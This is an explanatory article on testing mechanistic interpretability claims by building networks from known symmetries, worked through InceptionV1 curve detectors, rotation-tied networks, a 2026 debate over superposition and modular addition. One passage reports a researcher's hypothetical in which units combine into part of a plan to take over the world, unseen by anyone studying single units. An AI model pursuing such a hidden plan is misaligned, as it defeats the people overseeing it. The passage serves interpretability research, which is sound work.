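# Building networks from known symmetries to test explanations of trained networks

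## How the test works

Researchers often find symmetries in trained neural networks, where families of units are rotated, shifted or relabelled copies of one another and the weights between them repeat in a pattern. Such a pattern suggests an explanation of how the network computes its answers. One way to test the explanation is to build a second network that has the symmetries and as little else as possible, and see whether it performs as well as the first. This method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Much of the method's mathematics comes from a branch of engineering that designs networks with built-in symmetries.

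### Networks, loss and mechanistic explanations

A neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, into another, such as a score for each possible label. It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. A common choice, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, a ReLU unit with weights 2 and −1 that receives 3 and 4 outputs 6 − 4 = 2. The units between the input and output are called hidden units, and their values for a particular input are called activations.

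Training starts from random weights and adjusts them by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, averaged over a set of examples. For a network that forecasts temperature, the loss could be the average squared error, where a forecast of 18 degrees on a day that reaches 20 has a squared error of 4.

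Training produces a working function whose parameters no one chose. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) treat these parameters as implementing an algorithm, and see the field's job as working out which part of the network does which step. A mechanistic explanation describes how the weights and activations compute the output. For example, "this network recognises circles" only describes behaviour, whereas "this unit responds to circles because it adds up the activations of curve detectors arranged in a ring" is mechanistic. Such an explanation can be false even if the network recognises circles correctly.

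Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into breaking the network into parts, guessing what each part does, and checking the guess. They write that researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions, and that several convincing interpretations later turned out to be wrong. One check they list is building replacement parts for the network, which anyone with a sufficient explanation of its behaviour should be able to do.

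### Symmetry, group, equivariance, invariance

A symmetry is a transformation that leaves a stated property unchanged. For example, an equilateral triangle rotated by 120 degrees about its centre covers the same patch of paper as before. The property has to be stated because the rotation changes others, such as the position of each corner.

A group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone without leaving the set. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) uses the same triangle as its example. The triangle's group has six members: the rotations by 0, 120 and 240 degrees and three reflections. Doing any two in succession has the same effect as one of the six. The 120-degree rotation on its own is not a group, because doing it twice gives the 240-degree rotation, which is not in the set.

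A function can respect a group of symmetries in two ways, called equivariance and invariance. Both appear in a standard control exercise, in which a program must push a cart left or right to keep an upright pole on it from falling. van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020) point out in *MDP Homomorphic Networks* that a pole falling to the right calls for the mirror image of the strategy for one falling to the left. So if g is the mirror flip, x the situation and f the function that picks the push, f(gx) = g f(x). This is equivariance, which means that transforming the input transforms the output in a corresponding way. On the left side of the equation, g flips positions and speeds, while on the right side it swaps the labels "left" and "right". If f instead rates how promising the situation is, mirroring the situation should not change the rating, so f(gx) = f(x). This is invariance, the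 special case of equivariance in which g does nothing to the output.

Equivariance can also hold between the input and a hidden layer. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes families of curve detectors in an image classifier that are rotated copies of one another. Rotating the image around a point has about the same effect as shifting each detector's activation to the next detector. In this case, the g on the right side of the formula reorders the hidden units. The match is approximate because some of these families are missing rotated copies.

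### From an explanation to a prediction

Suppose that, according to some explanation, a trained network works through structure S. Then a network built with only S should perform about as well. If it does much worse, either S doesn't fully explain the trained network's performance or the new network was built badly. If it does about as well, S is enough for that level of performance on that data.

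That is a claim about sufficiency, so the trained network may still produce the same result some other way. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) presents networks that compute exactly the same function with nearly uncorrelated patterns of hidden activity.

A built network with thousands of adjustable numbers could do well for reasons unrelated to S. The fewer adjustable numbers the builder leaves, the more a good result has to come from the structure itself.

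"About as well" needs a number, and two are in use here. The loss gap is the built network's loss minus the trained network's loss on the same data. Loss recovered is the share of the trained network's improvement over a stated baseline that the built network achieves:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − built loss) / (baseline loss − trained loss)

For a ten-way classifier, guessing all labels with equal probability gives a loss of about 2.30 nats. If the trained network reaches 0.30 and the built one 0.50, the loss gap is 0.20, and the built network recovers 1.80 of the trained network's 2.00 improvement over guessing, or 90%. If the baseline is instead a crude method that looks only at average colour and reaches a loss of 0.80, the same built network recovers 0.30 of 0.50, or 60%. The networks are the same in both cases, so a figure for loss recovered means little without its baseline.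 A built network can also have a lower loss than the trained one, which makes the gap negative and the recovered share greater than 100%.

Both measures are averages over a dataset, so two networks with equal losses can fail on entirely different examples. Researchers therefore sometimes also compare accuracy, individual outputs, or the features inside the two networks.

### Four ways to build

**Weight tying and training.** Weight tying forces weights that a symmetry maps onto each other to have the same value. Olah and colleagues write the rule as W(a→b) = W(T(a)→T(b)), which means that the weight from unit a to unit b equals the weight from T(a) to T(b), the units that a and b become under the transformation T. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, already do this for shifts, since they apply the same weights at every position. Gradient descent then sets the values that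 the rule leaves free.

The ties are easy to get wrong. One of the article's authors recalls many conversations in 2012 in which people at whiteboards made mistakes about how rotated and shifted features should interact. Ready-made constructions now take a group and return the correct ties. A match from a network of this kind supports the symmetry as a constraint. It is weaker evidence about the particular values in the trained network, because the second round of training could reach different ones.

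The most demanding way to build the network is to calculate every weight from the explanation and train nothing, because gradient descent then cannot correct mistakes or fill gaps in the explanation. This method also needs the most detailed explanation. For example, a researcher who knows that a weight depends on the angle between two detectors cannot use it without a formula for that dependence.

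The builder mathematically derives the function with the lowest loss on the data among all functions that have the required equivariance or invariance. Suppose that a picture and its mirror image must receive the same prediction, that they are equally common, and that the right answers for them are 3 and 5. Under squared error, the best permitted prediction for both is 4. The derived function may be a formula with no layers or hidden units, so a match with the trained network directly supports an explanation of the network's outputs, but an explanation of its weights needs further evidence.

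**Average the trained weights over the group.** The builder starts from the trained network, keeps the part of each weight matrix that respects the symmetry and throws the rest away. For a layer with weight matrix W, the averaged matrix is

W' = (1/|G|) Σ R_out(g)⁻¹ W R_in(g),

with the sum running over every g in the group G, and |G| the number of its members. R_in(g) is the matrix that describes what g does to the units feeding the layer, and R_out(g) does the same for the units the layer feeds. Each term transforms the incoming activations, applies the trained weights and undoes the transformation on the way out. If W were already equivariant, every term would equal W.

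van der Pol and colleagues use this formula under the name "symmetrizer". They show that its result is always equivariant and that it leaves equivariant weights untouched. They put it to work for the first way of building, as a means of finding which weight matrices the symmetry permits, so that training can adjust a mixture of those and nothing else. When the R matrices only rotate, reflect or reshuffle, there is a further guarantee: *Exploiting weight-space symmetries for approximating curvature* (2026) contains a proof that the group average is then the nearest symmetric matrix to the original, measured by the sum of squared differences. No other equivariant matrix stays closer to what training produced.

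Zhou, Foit and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics*, average a trained model's outputs instead of its weights. They run the model on every transformed version of an input, transform each output back and take the mean. If the data and the correct answers both have the symmetry, the expected squared error cannot rise, and it falls by exactly the squared size of the model's non-symmetric part. This is useful to physicists who want better predictions, but it is close to useless for testing an explanation, because the loss was certain not to rise and every trained weight is still in place. The two kinds of averaging agree for a single linear layer, but they differ across several layers with ReLU or similar functions in between. There, averaging the weights can make the loss much worse, so a good loss afterwards is more informative.

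### Four detectors, worked through

Olah and colleagues describe a circuit in which four early curve detectors, 90 degrees apart, feed four later ones. Each later detector receives positive weights from the early detector with the same orientation and negative weights from the one with the opposite orientation. They picked these units because the pattern is unusually clean. The numbers below are invented. In a real image network, each number would be a small patch of weights, and the patch would rotate from one detector to the next.

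| Into (later layer) | from 0° | from 90° | from 180° | from 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 180° | −0.6 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 270° | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |

When a curve activates only the early 0° detector, with strength 1, the later layer receives 1.0 at 0° and −0.6 at 180°. Rotating the picture by 90° activates only the early 90° detector, and the later layer then receives 0.9 at 90° and −0.5 at 270°. An exactly equivariant layer would have given 1.0 and −0.6 at those two positions, so this layer is close to equivariant.

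The group consists of the four rotations, and each R(g) shifts activations cyclically by the corresponding number of places. For the 90-degree rotation, R_out(g)⁻¹ W R_in(g) is W with each entry replaced by the one that is one row down and one column to the right, wrapping around at the edges. Averaging the four shifted tables therefore replaces each weight with the mean of its diagonal. The same-orientation weights become (1.0 + 0.9 + 1.1 + 1.0)/4 = 1.0, the opposite-orientation weights become (−0.5 − 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.5)/4 = −0.5, and the zeros stay zero.

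So the 16 weights reduce to 4 free numbers, one for each relative orientation: the same, a quarter-turn forward, opposite, and a quarter-turn back. Two of the four happen to be zero here.

The part that the averaging discarded is about 9% as large as the trained weights, measured by the usual matrix norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The trained weights have a norm of √5.04, or about 2.24. The discarded part has four non-zero entries, each 0.1 in size, so its norm is √0.04 = 0.2.

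That percentage alone settles little, because a small part of a matrix can greatly affect the loss. The builder still has to put the averaged weights into the network and run it. The percentage is useful for comparing candidate groups. If the detectors were fully interchangeable, all 24 ways of reordering them would be symmetries. Averaging over those leaves only two free numbers, 1.0 for matching orientations and about −0.17 for every other pair, and discards 37% of the norm, so full interchangeability fits badly. Adding mirror flips to the four rotations, such as the flip that swaps the 90° and 270° detectors, leaves the discarded share at 9%, so this table doesn't distinguish rotations alone from rotations with reflections.

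### Symmetries of the data, the function and the parameters

The word "symmetry" can refer to the data, the function or the parameters. A symmetry of the data is a transformation that leaves the collection of examples statistically the same. For example, rotation is a symmetry of galaxy photographs because no orientation in the sky is special. A symmetry of the function is an invariance or equivariance of the network's input-output mapping. A symmetry of the parameters is a change to the weights that leaves that function unchanged.

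Some changes to a network's weights leave its output the same for every input. The standard example is swapping two hidden units along with their incoming and outgoing weights. With ReLU units, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the output unchanged. Zhao and colleagues catalogue many such changes, along with looser ones that alter the function but preserve the loss. These symmetries come from the architecture and exist before training, whatever the task, so they don't explain how a trained network solves its task.

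Any relabelling of hidden units preserves the function if it is carried through the whole network. In the detectors, only a few relabellings also leave the table of weights unchanged, and an explanation from symmetry is about those few.

A network stores its units in an arbitrary order, so a researcher must work out which units are rotated copies of which before averaging anything. If the four detectors were stored in the order 0°, 180°, 90°, 270° and the researcher assumed that each was a quarter-turn from the last, averaging would spread the four opposite-orientation weights into eight weights of about −0.25. The built network might well fail because the units were mislabeled.

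A trained network does not always have the symmetries of its subject matter. Zhou and colleagues studied models that predict how fluids move. In one dataset, of cold gas moving past hot gas, the equations are unchanged by mirror reflection, but the gas in the training samples has a preferred direction of motion, and the trained model does not have the mirror symmetry. In another, of shear flow, the starting conditions break a symmetry of the equations, and averaging the model's outputs brought no improvement.

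When the data do have a symmetry, theory partly connects it to the weights. Zhao and colleagues report that if the initial weights of a two-layer ReLU network share the data's symmetry, gradient descent preserves it at every step. Ordinary training starts from random weights, which do not share the symmetry, so any symmetry found afterwards developed during training and is usually only approximate.

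### Detecting a symmetry

The simplest check is to rotate images that strongly activate one detector and see whether the other detectors respond in the expected order, as Olah and colleagues recommend for curve detectors. A whole network can be checked in a similar way, by transforming many inputs and comparing the outputs. These checks establish a symmetry of the function the network computes, or of its units' responses, but they don't show which weights produce it.

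*Observable- and Positional-Encoding-Dependent Symmetry Readout from Neural Network Weights* (Chiba, Sugiyama and Uranishi, 2026) defines a symmetry score for a network's weights. The score is the size of the change that a transformation causes in a quantity computed from the weights, divided by the quantity's original size. A score of zero means perfect symmetry. The researcher has to supply the transformations to try, so the method does not discover symmetry groups on its own.

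In the four-detector example, when the quantity is the whole weight table, the 90-degree rotation scores 0.15 and swapping only the 0° and 90° detectors scores 0.64. By these scores, the rotation looks like a symmetry and the swap does not, which is correct.

A coarser measure is the total size of the weights into each later detector, which comes to 1.5, 1.3, 1.7 and 1.5. The rotation scores 0.16 on this measure and the swap scores 0.09, so the false symmetry looks better than the true one. This happens because the totals don't show which early detector each weight came from.

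Chiba and colleagues found that the way a network's input is encoded also affects whether a symmetry can appear in its weights. They trained small networks to store two-dimensional shapes. Given a point, each network outputs the distance to the shape's edge. Before the first layer, a fixed encoding turned the point's coordinates into sines and cosines. With an encoding built on two perpendicular axes, a 90-degree rotation swaps encoded values and flips some signs, so a square's symmetry can appear in the first layer's weights. A 120-degree rotation corresponds to no linear operation on those values, so a triangle's threefold symmetry cannot appear exactly in the weights, even if the network's outputs have it. With an encoding built on three axes 120 degrees apart, the weights can show 120-degree rotations but not 90-degree ones.

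The researchers' main measure was the first layer's weight matrix multiplied by its own transpose, which stays the same when hidden units change places. For two shapes with sixfold symmetry, a hexagon and a six-pointed star, a 60-degree rotation scored between 0.33 and 0.39 with the three-axis encoding and between 0.71 and 0.81 with the two-axis one. Even the lower scores are far above 0.05, the threshold below which the researchers would count a symmetry as detected, so they rely on the differences between scores and do not claim to have detected the symmetry at any single angle.

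## Rotated feature detectors in an image classifier

The curve detectors in the previous section belong to InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier from Google. Given a photograph, it scores 1,000 possible labels, many of them kinds of animal. It was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Around 2020, a group of researchers, most of them at OpenAI, studied the network unit by unit and used what they learned to build two networks of their own. They forced a rotation symmetry on one and trained its remaining free weights by gradient descent, and they wrote the other by hand.

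InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so a single "curve detector" is a grid of identical detectors, and shifting the image shifts their activations. The architecture guarantees this symmetry, but nothing in it requires the symmetries discussed below, which involve rotations, mirror flips and changes of size and colour.

To find out what a unit responds to, the researchers looked at photographs that activate it strongly. They also used feature visualisation, which starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation as far as possible. For a curve detector, this produces an image full of curves in one orientation.

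### Families of transformed copies

Many units in InceptionV1 are slightly altered versions of one another, and Olah and colleagues group them by the type of alteration. Rotated copies are especially common in the early layers, which detect edges, lines and curves. The layer mixed3b, for example, has ten curve detectors. If their orientations were evenly spaced around the circle, neighbours would be 36 degrees apart.

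The number of distinct rotated copies depends on the feature's symmetry. A curve looks different after anything less than a full turn, but a line looks the same after half a turn, so a family of line detectors only has to cover 180 degrees. Some detectors for hatched textures repeat after 90 degrees.

Scaled copies of a detector, by contrast, usually sit in different layers. The network has small circle detectors in its early layers and large ones in later layers. Units also form families that vary by hue. A colour centre-surround unit responds to one hue in the middle of its patch and the opposite hue around it. The network has versions of this unit for different hues as late as the seventh or eighth layer.

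A colour-contrast detector responds to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, say red on the left and cyan on the right. Moving both hues halfway round the colour wheel swaps them, and so does rotating the detector by 180 degrees, so doing both leaves the detector unchanged. A full set with eight hues and eight orientations would therefore need 32 units instead of 64.

In the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects, rotated copies become less prominent and horizontally mirrored pairs become common. Some pairs detect dog snouts pointing left or right, and others detect a person to the left or right of an animal. This fits the photographs, in which a dog may face either way but is seldom upside down.

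Other families fit the mathematical definition less well. Some units detect the same dog head with a longer or shorter snout, and a network trained on photographs of places has units that differ in camera perspective. Olah and colleagues regard these as essentially the same phenomenon, but concede that some families don't form a group or don't correspond to a simple operation on the image. Such families are a problem for building networks, because tying weights requires a rule for how each transformation maps one unit to another.

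### Circuits with symmetric weights

The weights between these families are related by the same transformations as the units. Olah and colleagues distinguish three cases, according to whether the inputs, the outputs, or both come in transformed copies.

In the first case, rotation-invariant inputs feed rotated outputs. A high-low frequency detector responds where fine detail on one side meets a smooth region on the other, as where a sharp object stands against a blurred background. It draws on two combinations of units in the previous layer, one for fine detail and one for smoothness, neither of which depends much on orientation. Its weights are positive for fine detail on one side and for smoothness on the other. In a detector turned by 90 degrees, the same pattern of weights is turned by 90 degrees. Let W_θ(a, p) be the weight into the detector with orientation θ from input a at position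 p. Then

W_θ(a, p) = W_0(a, R_θ⁻¹ p),

where R_θ⁻¹ p is the position p turned back by θ. One template, W_0, supplies the weights for the whole family.

The second case has rotated inputs and an invariant output. A unit that responds to purple surrounded by green receives positive weights from green-purple contrast detectors around a ring, each with its purple side facing the centre. Rotating the image moves each activation to the next detector, at the next place on the ring. The weight there is the same, so the sum doesn't change. Olah and colleagues point out that this is the first weight pattern transposed, with inputs and outputs exchanged.

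The network builds several shape detectors this way. It detects circles by combining detectors for small edges at right angles to lines from the centre, and it detects diverging lines by combining detectors for edges that point outward from the centre. Small curve detectors combine into a small circle detector and, in later layers, large ones combine into a large circle detector, so the circuit itself has scaled copies. In a mirror version, detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads feed a unit that responds to both.

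When both inputs and outputs come in copies, the weight has to depend on the relation between the two. Between two layers of centre-surround units, a unit receives positive weights from units with the same hue, negative weights from units with a slightly different hue, and weights near zero from units with a very different one. The hues themselves don't matter, only the distance between them on the colour wheel. For rotation, the corresponding rule is

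W_θ(φ, p) = W_0(φ − θ, R_θ⁻¹ p),

where φ is the orientation of the input detector. Four early and four later detectors joined by patches of 5 by 5 weights have 400 weights in all, and this rule leaves 100 of them free.

The four curve detectors described earlier follow this rule. In mixed3a, the layer before mixed3b, a curve detector also responds weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees. The researchers call these responses echoes. The detectors in mixed3b don't have them, which suggests that the negative weights between opposite orientations serve to remove them.

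Suppose each early detector responds with strength 1 to its own curve and 0.3 to the opposite curve. The later detector uses the averaged weights from before, 1.0 for the early detector of the same curve and −0.5 for the detector of the opposite curve. When its own curve appears, the later detector receives 1.0 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. When the opposite curve appears, it receives 1.0 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.2, which ReLU turns into zero. The negative weight therefore removes the response to the opposite curve while keeping most of the response to the detector's own curve.

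A circuit can also treat two symmetries differently. Line detectors receive input from colour-contrast detectors, since a line often separates regions of different colour. Whatever the hues, a contrast across the line excites the line detector and a contrast along the line inhibits it. Rotating the image changes which line detector responds, while changing the hues has little effect, so the circuit is equivariant to rotation and invariant to hue.

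The hue units, like the curve detectors, are favourable examples. Olah and colleagues chose them because their weights are simple, and mention other units that respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, and have more complicated weights. They also warn that a unit may be wired slightly differently from its relatives, so an explanation that treats it as an exact copy would be incomplete. The article shows the patterns in diagrams but does not report what fraction of the weights these patterns account for.

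### A network forced to have 16 rotations

Researchers had already built networks from symmetries like these. When a network without convolution is trained on images, its first layer learns many copies of the same small striped filters, at different positions, orientations and sizes. Convolution builds in the copies at different positions, so the network needs much less data. The first layer of a trained convolutional network still contains copies that differ in orientation, size and hue. A 2011 model went further and used a single filter at every position, orientation and size.

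Olah and colleagues extended the idea to a whole network. They designed a classifier loosely modelled on InceptionV1 and trained it on ImageNet. They forced half of its units to come in families of 16 rotated copies, 22.5 degrees apart, and the other half to be invariant to rotation. They tied the weights before training, so gradient descent determined what each template detected, but not whether it had rotated copies.

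In mixed3b, the researchers found counterparts to many of InceptionV1's large rotated families. These included curve detectors, divot detectors, which respond to sharp curves, and boundary detectors, which use several cues to find the edge of an object. Others detected fur that parts in a particular direction. But the network's accuracy on test images was "abysmal", which the researchers attributed to not having tried to tune it.

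They still counted the result as a successful prediction. They worried that people who interpret networks by inspection can fool themselves, and a prediction made before the network exists is harder to fit to the evidence afterwards. If InceptionV1's supposed curve family were really a loose collection of units with different functions, a network limited to exact copies might well have learned something else.

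The design gave every template in the equivariant half 16 rotated copies, so the existence of rotated families in the new network is no evidence for the researchers' explanation. The researchers could still have been wrong about which features the templates would learn. Training could have filled the families with features that InceptionV1 doesn't have, but in many cases it filled them with familiar ones.

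Similar features might have appeared without the constraint, though. The two networks had related designs and learned from the same photographs, and the group found curve detectors in every vision model it examined in detail. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) reports that both vision and language models contain units whose activation patterns recur across separately trained models. Some of the agreement between InceptionV1 and the rotation network may therefore come from what photographs contain. A third network, with as many weight ties but the wrong symmetry, would have helped to separate the two explanations. If it learned no curve detectors, the rotation constraint would explain more of the agreement.

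The comparison also matched kinds of feature, not individual units. InceptionV1 has ten curve detectors, while the built network has 16 units in each family. Even if the ten were evenly spaced, a half-turn would be the only rotation short of a full turn that maps both families onto themselves. The researchers matched the families by looking at what the units respond to. They did not give a numerical measure of similarity or say how many families had no counterpart.

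Either lack of tuning or the symmetry itself could explain the poor accuracy. In a layer of 512 units, 256 equivariant units in families of 16 would hold only 16 different templates. That may suit curves, which occur in every orientation, but a detector for a standing dog would have 15 rotated copies that rarely activate. InceptionV1's middle layers have fewer rotated families and more mirrored pairs, so a network that allowed only 16-fold rotation or complete invariance both enforced the explanation and departed from it.

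A test that followed the findings more closely would build rotations into the early layers and mirror flips into the middle ones, and would tune the network as carefully as the one it is compared with. The difference in loss would then be evidence about the symmetries. Olah and colleagues suggest that natural symmetries could guide the choice of which to build into each layer.

### Curve detectors with hand-set weights

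The second construction used no gradient descent. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) reverse-engineered InceptionV1's curve detectors from their weights, then used the main ideas to write the weights of a small network by hand. Because no training followed, a wrong idea about how InceptionV1 detects curves would have stayed in the new network's weights.

The researchers had already tested the natural detectors by rotating images and recording every detector's response. Each detector's response had a bell-shaped peak around its preferred orientation, and as one detector stopped responding, the next began. They also drew curves of known radius and orientation, and the best of these drawings raised a detector's activation as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and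 found that one detector's strong responses largely went with visible curves.

According to Cammarata and colleagues, the network builds its curve detectors out of detectors for lines and edges. Someone could set the weights for a simplified curve detector by hand. A curve's direction changes steadily along its length. For example, an arch like the top of a circle rises at its left end, is level in the middle and falls at its right end. To detect this arch, a unit could add the outputs of a detector for rising lines on the left, one for level lines in the middle and one for falling lines on the right, each with a weight of 1, then subtract 1.5 from the total and apply ReLU.

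Suppose each line detector responds with strength 1 to a line in its preferred direction, 0.5 to a line 30 degrees away and 0 to a line 60 degrees away. Suppose also that the ends of the arch slope by 30 degrees.

| Image | Left | Middle | Right | Sum minus 1.5 | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Level straight line | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Upside-down arch | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

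The unit responds strongly to the arch, weakly to the straight line and not at all to the upside-down arch. The natural detectors also respond partially to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations. A straight edge is effectively a curve with an infinite radius.

Symmetry then determines the rest of the family. To make a detector turned by 90 degrees, the builder moves each weight a quarter-turn around the centre and connects it to the line detector that is a quarter-turn further round. Both changes are necessary, because moving the weights without changing the line detectors would produce a unit that responds to horizontal lines where the rotated curve is vertical. The same rule describes the weights in circuits whose inputs and outputs both rotate, but here the builder uses it to calculate them.

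Cammarata and colleagues showed drawn curves to their artificial detectors and the natural ones and measured the activations. The artificial detectors approximated the natural ones over a range of radii and orientations. This is much closer to a test of mechanism than the rotation network was, because it compares particular units on particular inputs and they had chosen the weights for stated reasons. The result supports the claim that combining lines and edges in this way is enough to produce the natural detectors' main pattern of response.

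The two sets of weights could still differ, because a detector could respond similarly to drawn curves using different intermediate features. The builders also knew how the natural detectors respond before they set the weights, so the result is less of a prediction than the rotation network's features were.

Curves also vary in more than radius and orientation, and the natural detectors respond to curves of almost any colour, brightness and texture. In InceptionV1, units that detect shape gradually take in more information from units that detect texture and colour. A copy made only from lines and edges would lack that information, and testing the copy on drawings that vary only in radius and orientation wouldn't reveal the loss. Feature visualisations also show a weak preference for short lines perpendicular to the curve, which the simple design above doesn't include.

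An approximate match can also hide differences in detail. Barely visible changes to a drawing can shift the natural detectors' activation by several standard deviations. Smooth, regular hand-set weights could reproduce the overall pattern without this sensitivity. The sensitivity may be noise to someone who wants to know how the network detects curves, but it would matter to someone who wants to predict the network's mistakes.

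To measure the loss gap, a builder would have to replace the natural detectors in InceptionV1 with the artificial ones, leave the later layers unchanged, and run the network on photographs. Similar activations on drawn curves don't show how well the network would classify those photographs, because the later layers learned to use the natural detectors' exact activations, including any part unrelated to curves. A small mismatch on the drawings could therefore have a large effect or no effect on the labels.

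### The missing curve detectors

The ten natural curve detectors don't divide the circle evenly. Their responses leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of orientations. This complicates an explanation from rotation symmetry, because no single turn of the image moves every detector's activation to the next detector. Averaging the weights over ten equal rotations would therefore mix weights that don't correspond.

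The missing detectors may exist, but not as single units. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) looks for them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that takes the activations of one layer and learns to write them as a sum of a few patterns from a long list. Each pattern can involve many units. The method found more curve detectors, which fill some of the earlier gaps. It also split some polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things, into patterns with a more uniform meaning.

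Rotating the image may then carry one pattern of activity to the next even where it doesn't carry one unit to the next. The averaging formula in the previous section still applies, because its R matrices can mix units as well as reorder them, but the builder first has to find the patterns. A network forced to have 16 complete copies might then match what InceptionV1 represents more closely than a count of its curve units suggests.

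The new detectors don't show that InceptionV1 uses each of these patterns as a separate feature. If a curve at 18 degrees activates the units for 0 and 36 degrees at half strength, an autoencoder with more patterns than it needs could assign one to this combination, even if the network only ever uses the two units separately. More generally, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that such methods can recover interpretable features even from networks that don't pack extra features into their units.

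According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer with d dimensions can represent many more than d features by giving them overlapping patterns of activity. Many units would then be polysemantic, meaning that each takes part in several features. The review describes the hypothesis as unproven for large language models and adds that finding polysemantic units isn't enough to establish it. If superposition is common, someone who inspects one unit at a time may miss a family of rotated copies of a feature.

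### Cammarata's 2026 essay

Cammarata had helped make the case for superposition. On 15 October 2026, he published an essay, "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". In it, he argues that the early evidence was misread and that most units have one central meaning. He now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models.

His main example is unit 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1, which responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In 2020, Cammarata and Olah's group presented it as a clear case of unrelated concepts sharing a unit. He now thinks it detects a V shape. His evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, is that the unit also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. But according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a later revision, dated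 30 October, clarifies that the unit does detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalisation", in which a unit starts with one meaning and gains related ones. He gives the example of a language-model unit that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each meaning is connected to the one before it, even though the first and last look unrelated.

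He also describes more than a hundred units in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. If one of these units detects "facing left" in general, its partner in a mirrored family should detect "facing right" for the same range of objects. If the two mirrored each other for dogs but not for cars, that would be evidence against either the single meaning or the symmetry. Researchers could check this by flipping photographs, as they rotated images to test the curve detectors.

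Most of the public argument has been about language models. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open model. The audit counted the positive and negative sides of each unit's activation separately, as "neuron poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main function, about 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

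In 2023, he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 units in an older model, GPT-2 XL. With current AI tools, he estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. Sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so it can't explain the rise, but a change in what counts as "one main meaning" could explain some of it. Comparing the 1.7% with the 90% for Qwen3-32B would be a mistake, because the model changed as well as the tools.

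Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's standard for what counts as a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He said he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. A broad enough description can fit almost any collection of images, so the description also has to rule things out. The V-shape account does this to some extent, since it implies that round shapes should not activate the unit.

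Nanda also worries that researchers may understand part of what a unit does with no guarantee that they have found the rest. In his example, a unit for pointed objects combines with a unit for socks to form part of a plan to take over the world, and someone who studied either unit on its own would see nothing alarming. This objection would hold even if every unit had one main meaning, because it is about what units do together.

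Independent evidence partly supports Cammarata's claim that larger models have units with narrower meanings. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* covers models from 80 million to 30 billion parameters and finds that the units which recur across models become more selective as models grow. But the recurring units also become a smaller share of the total, so the finding provides little evidence about the majority of units, which his percentages describe.

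IBTimes UK reports that an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon treated the essay as a historic moment, while sceptics urged restraint until a technical companion paper appears. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic article in Hyperdimensional, warns that Cammarata "may well not be right", or may be right about the result but wrong about its meaning. Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis.

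The audit percentages measure how many units have a meaning someone can describe, but not how much of each unit's activity the description accounts for or how the rest affects the network's loss. Building replacements would address both points. For unit 55, a researcher could write a V-shape detector, substitute its output for the unit's activation and run InceptionV1 on photographs of cats, cars and other things. If the loss stayed the same, the V shape would be a sufficient description of what the unit contributes to the network. If the network began to confuse cats with other pointed things, the unit must have been carrying information about cats beyond their outline. Testing Nanda's second objection would require replacing many units at once, because changing only one unit can't reveal an interaction between two.

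## Modular addition from sines and cosines

Modular addition is defined by a formula and has an exact symmetry, whereas photographs have only approximate symmetries and no formula determines which ones contain dogs. A small table can hold every example of modular addition, and researchers have written down weights that solve the task without training.

The task is to compute a + b mod p, the remainder when the sum of two whole numbers, a and b, is divided by a fixed number p. For example, a clock face uses p = 12, and six hours after 9 o'clock is 3 o'clock because 15 leaves a remainder of 3. Most experiments use a prime p such as 59 or 113. The network receives a and b as arbitrary symbols, so the input doesn't encode that 7 comes after 6. The network scores each of the p possible answers and predicts the highest-scoring one.

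### From shifts to cosines

Place the possible answers around a circle. Adding s to a moves the right answer s places round the circle, and adding t to b moves it t more places. Let S(a, b, c) be the score for answer c. A network that fully respects this symmetry satisfies

S(a + s, b + t, c + s + t) = S(a, b, c)

for every s and t, where all sums are mod p. Setting s = −a and t = −b gives S(a, b, c) = S(0, 0, c − a − b), so the score can depend only on how far c is from the right answer. For p = 113, this reduces the 1,442,897 numbers in the full table of scores to 113.

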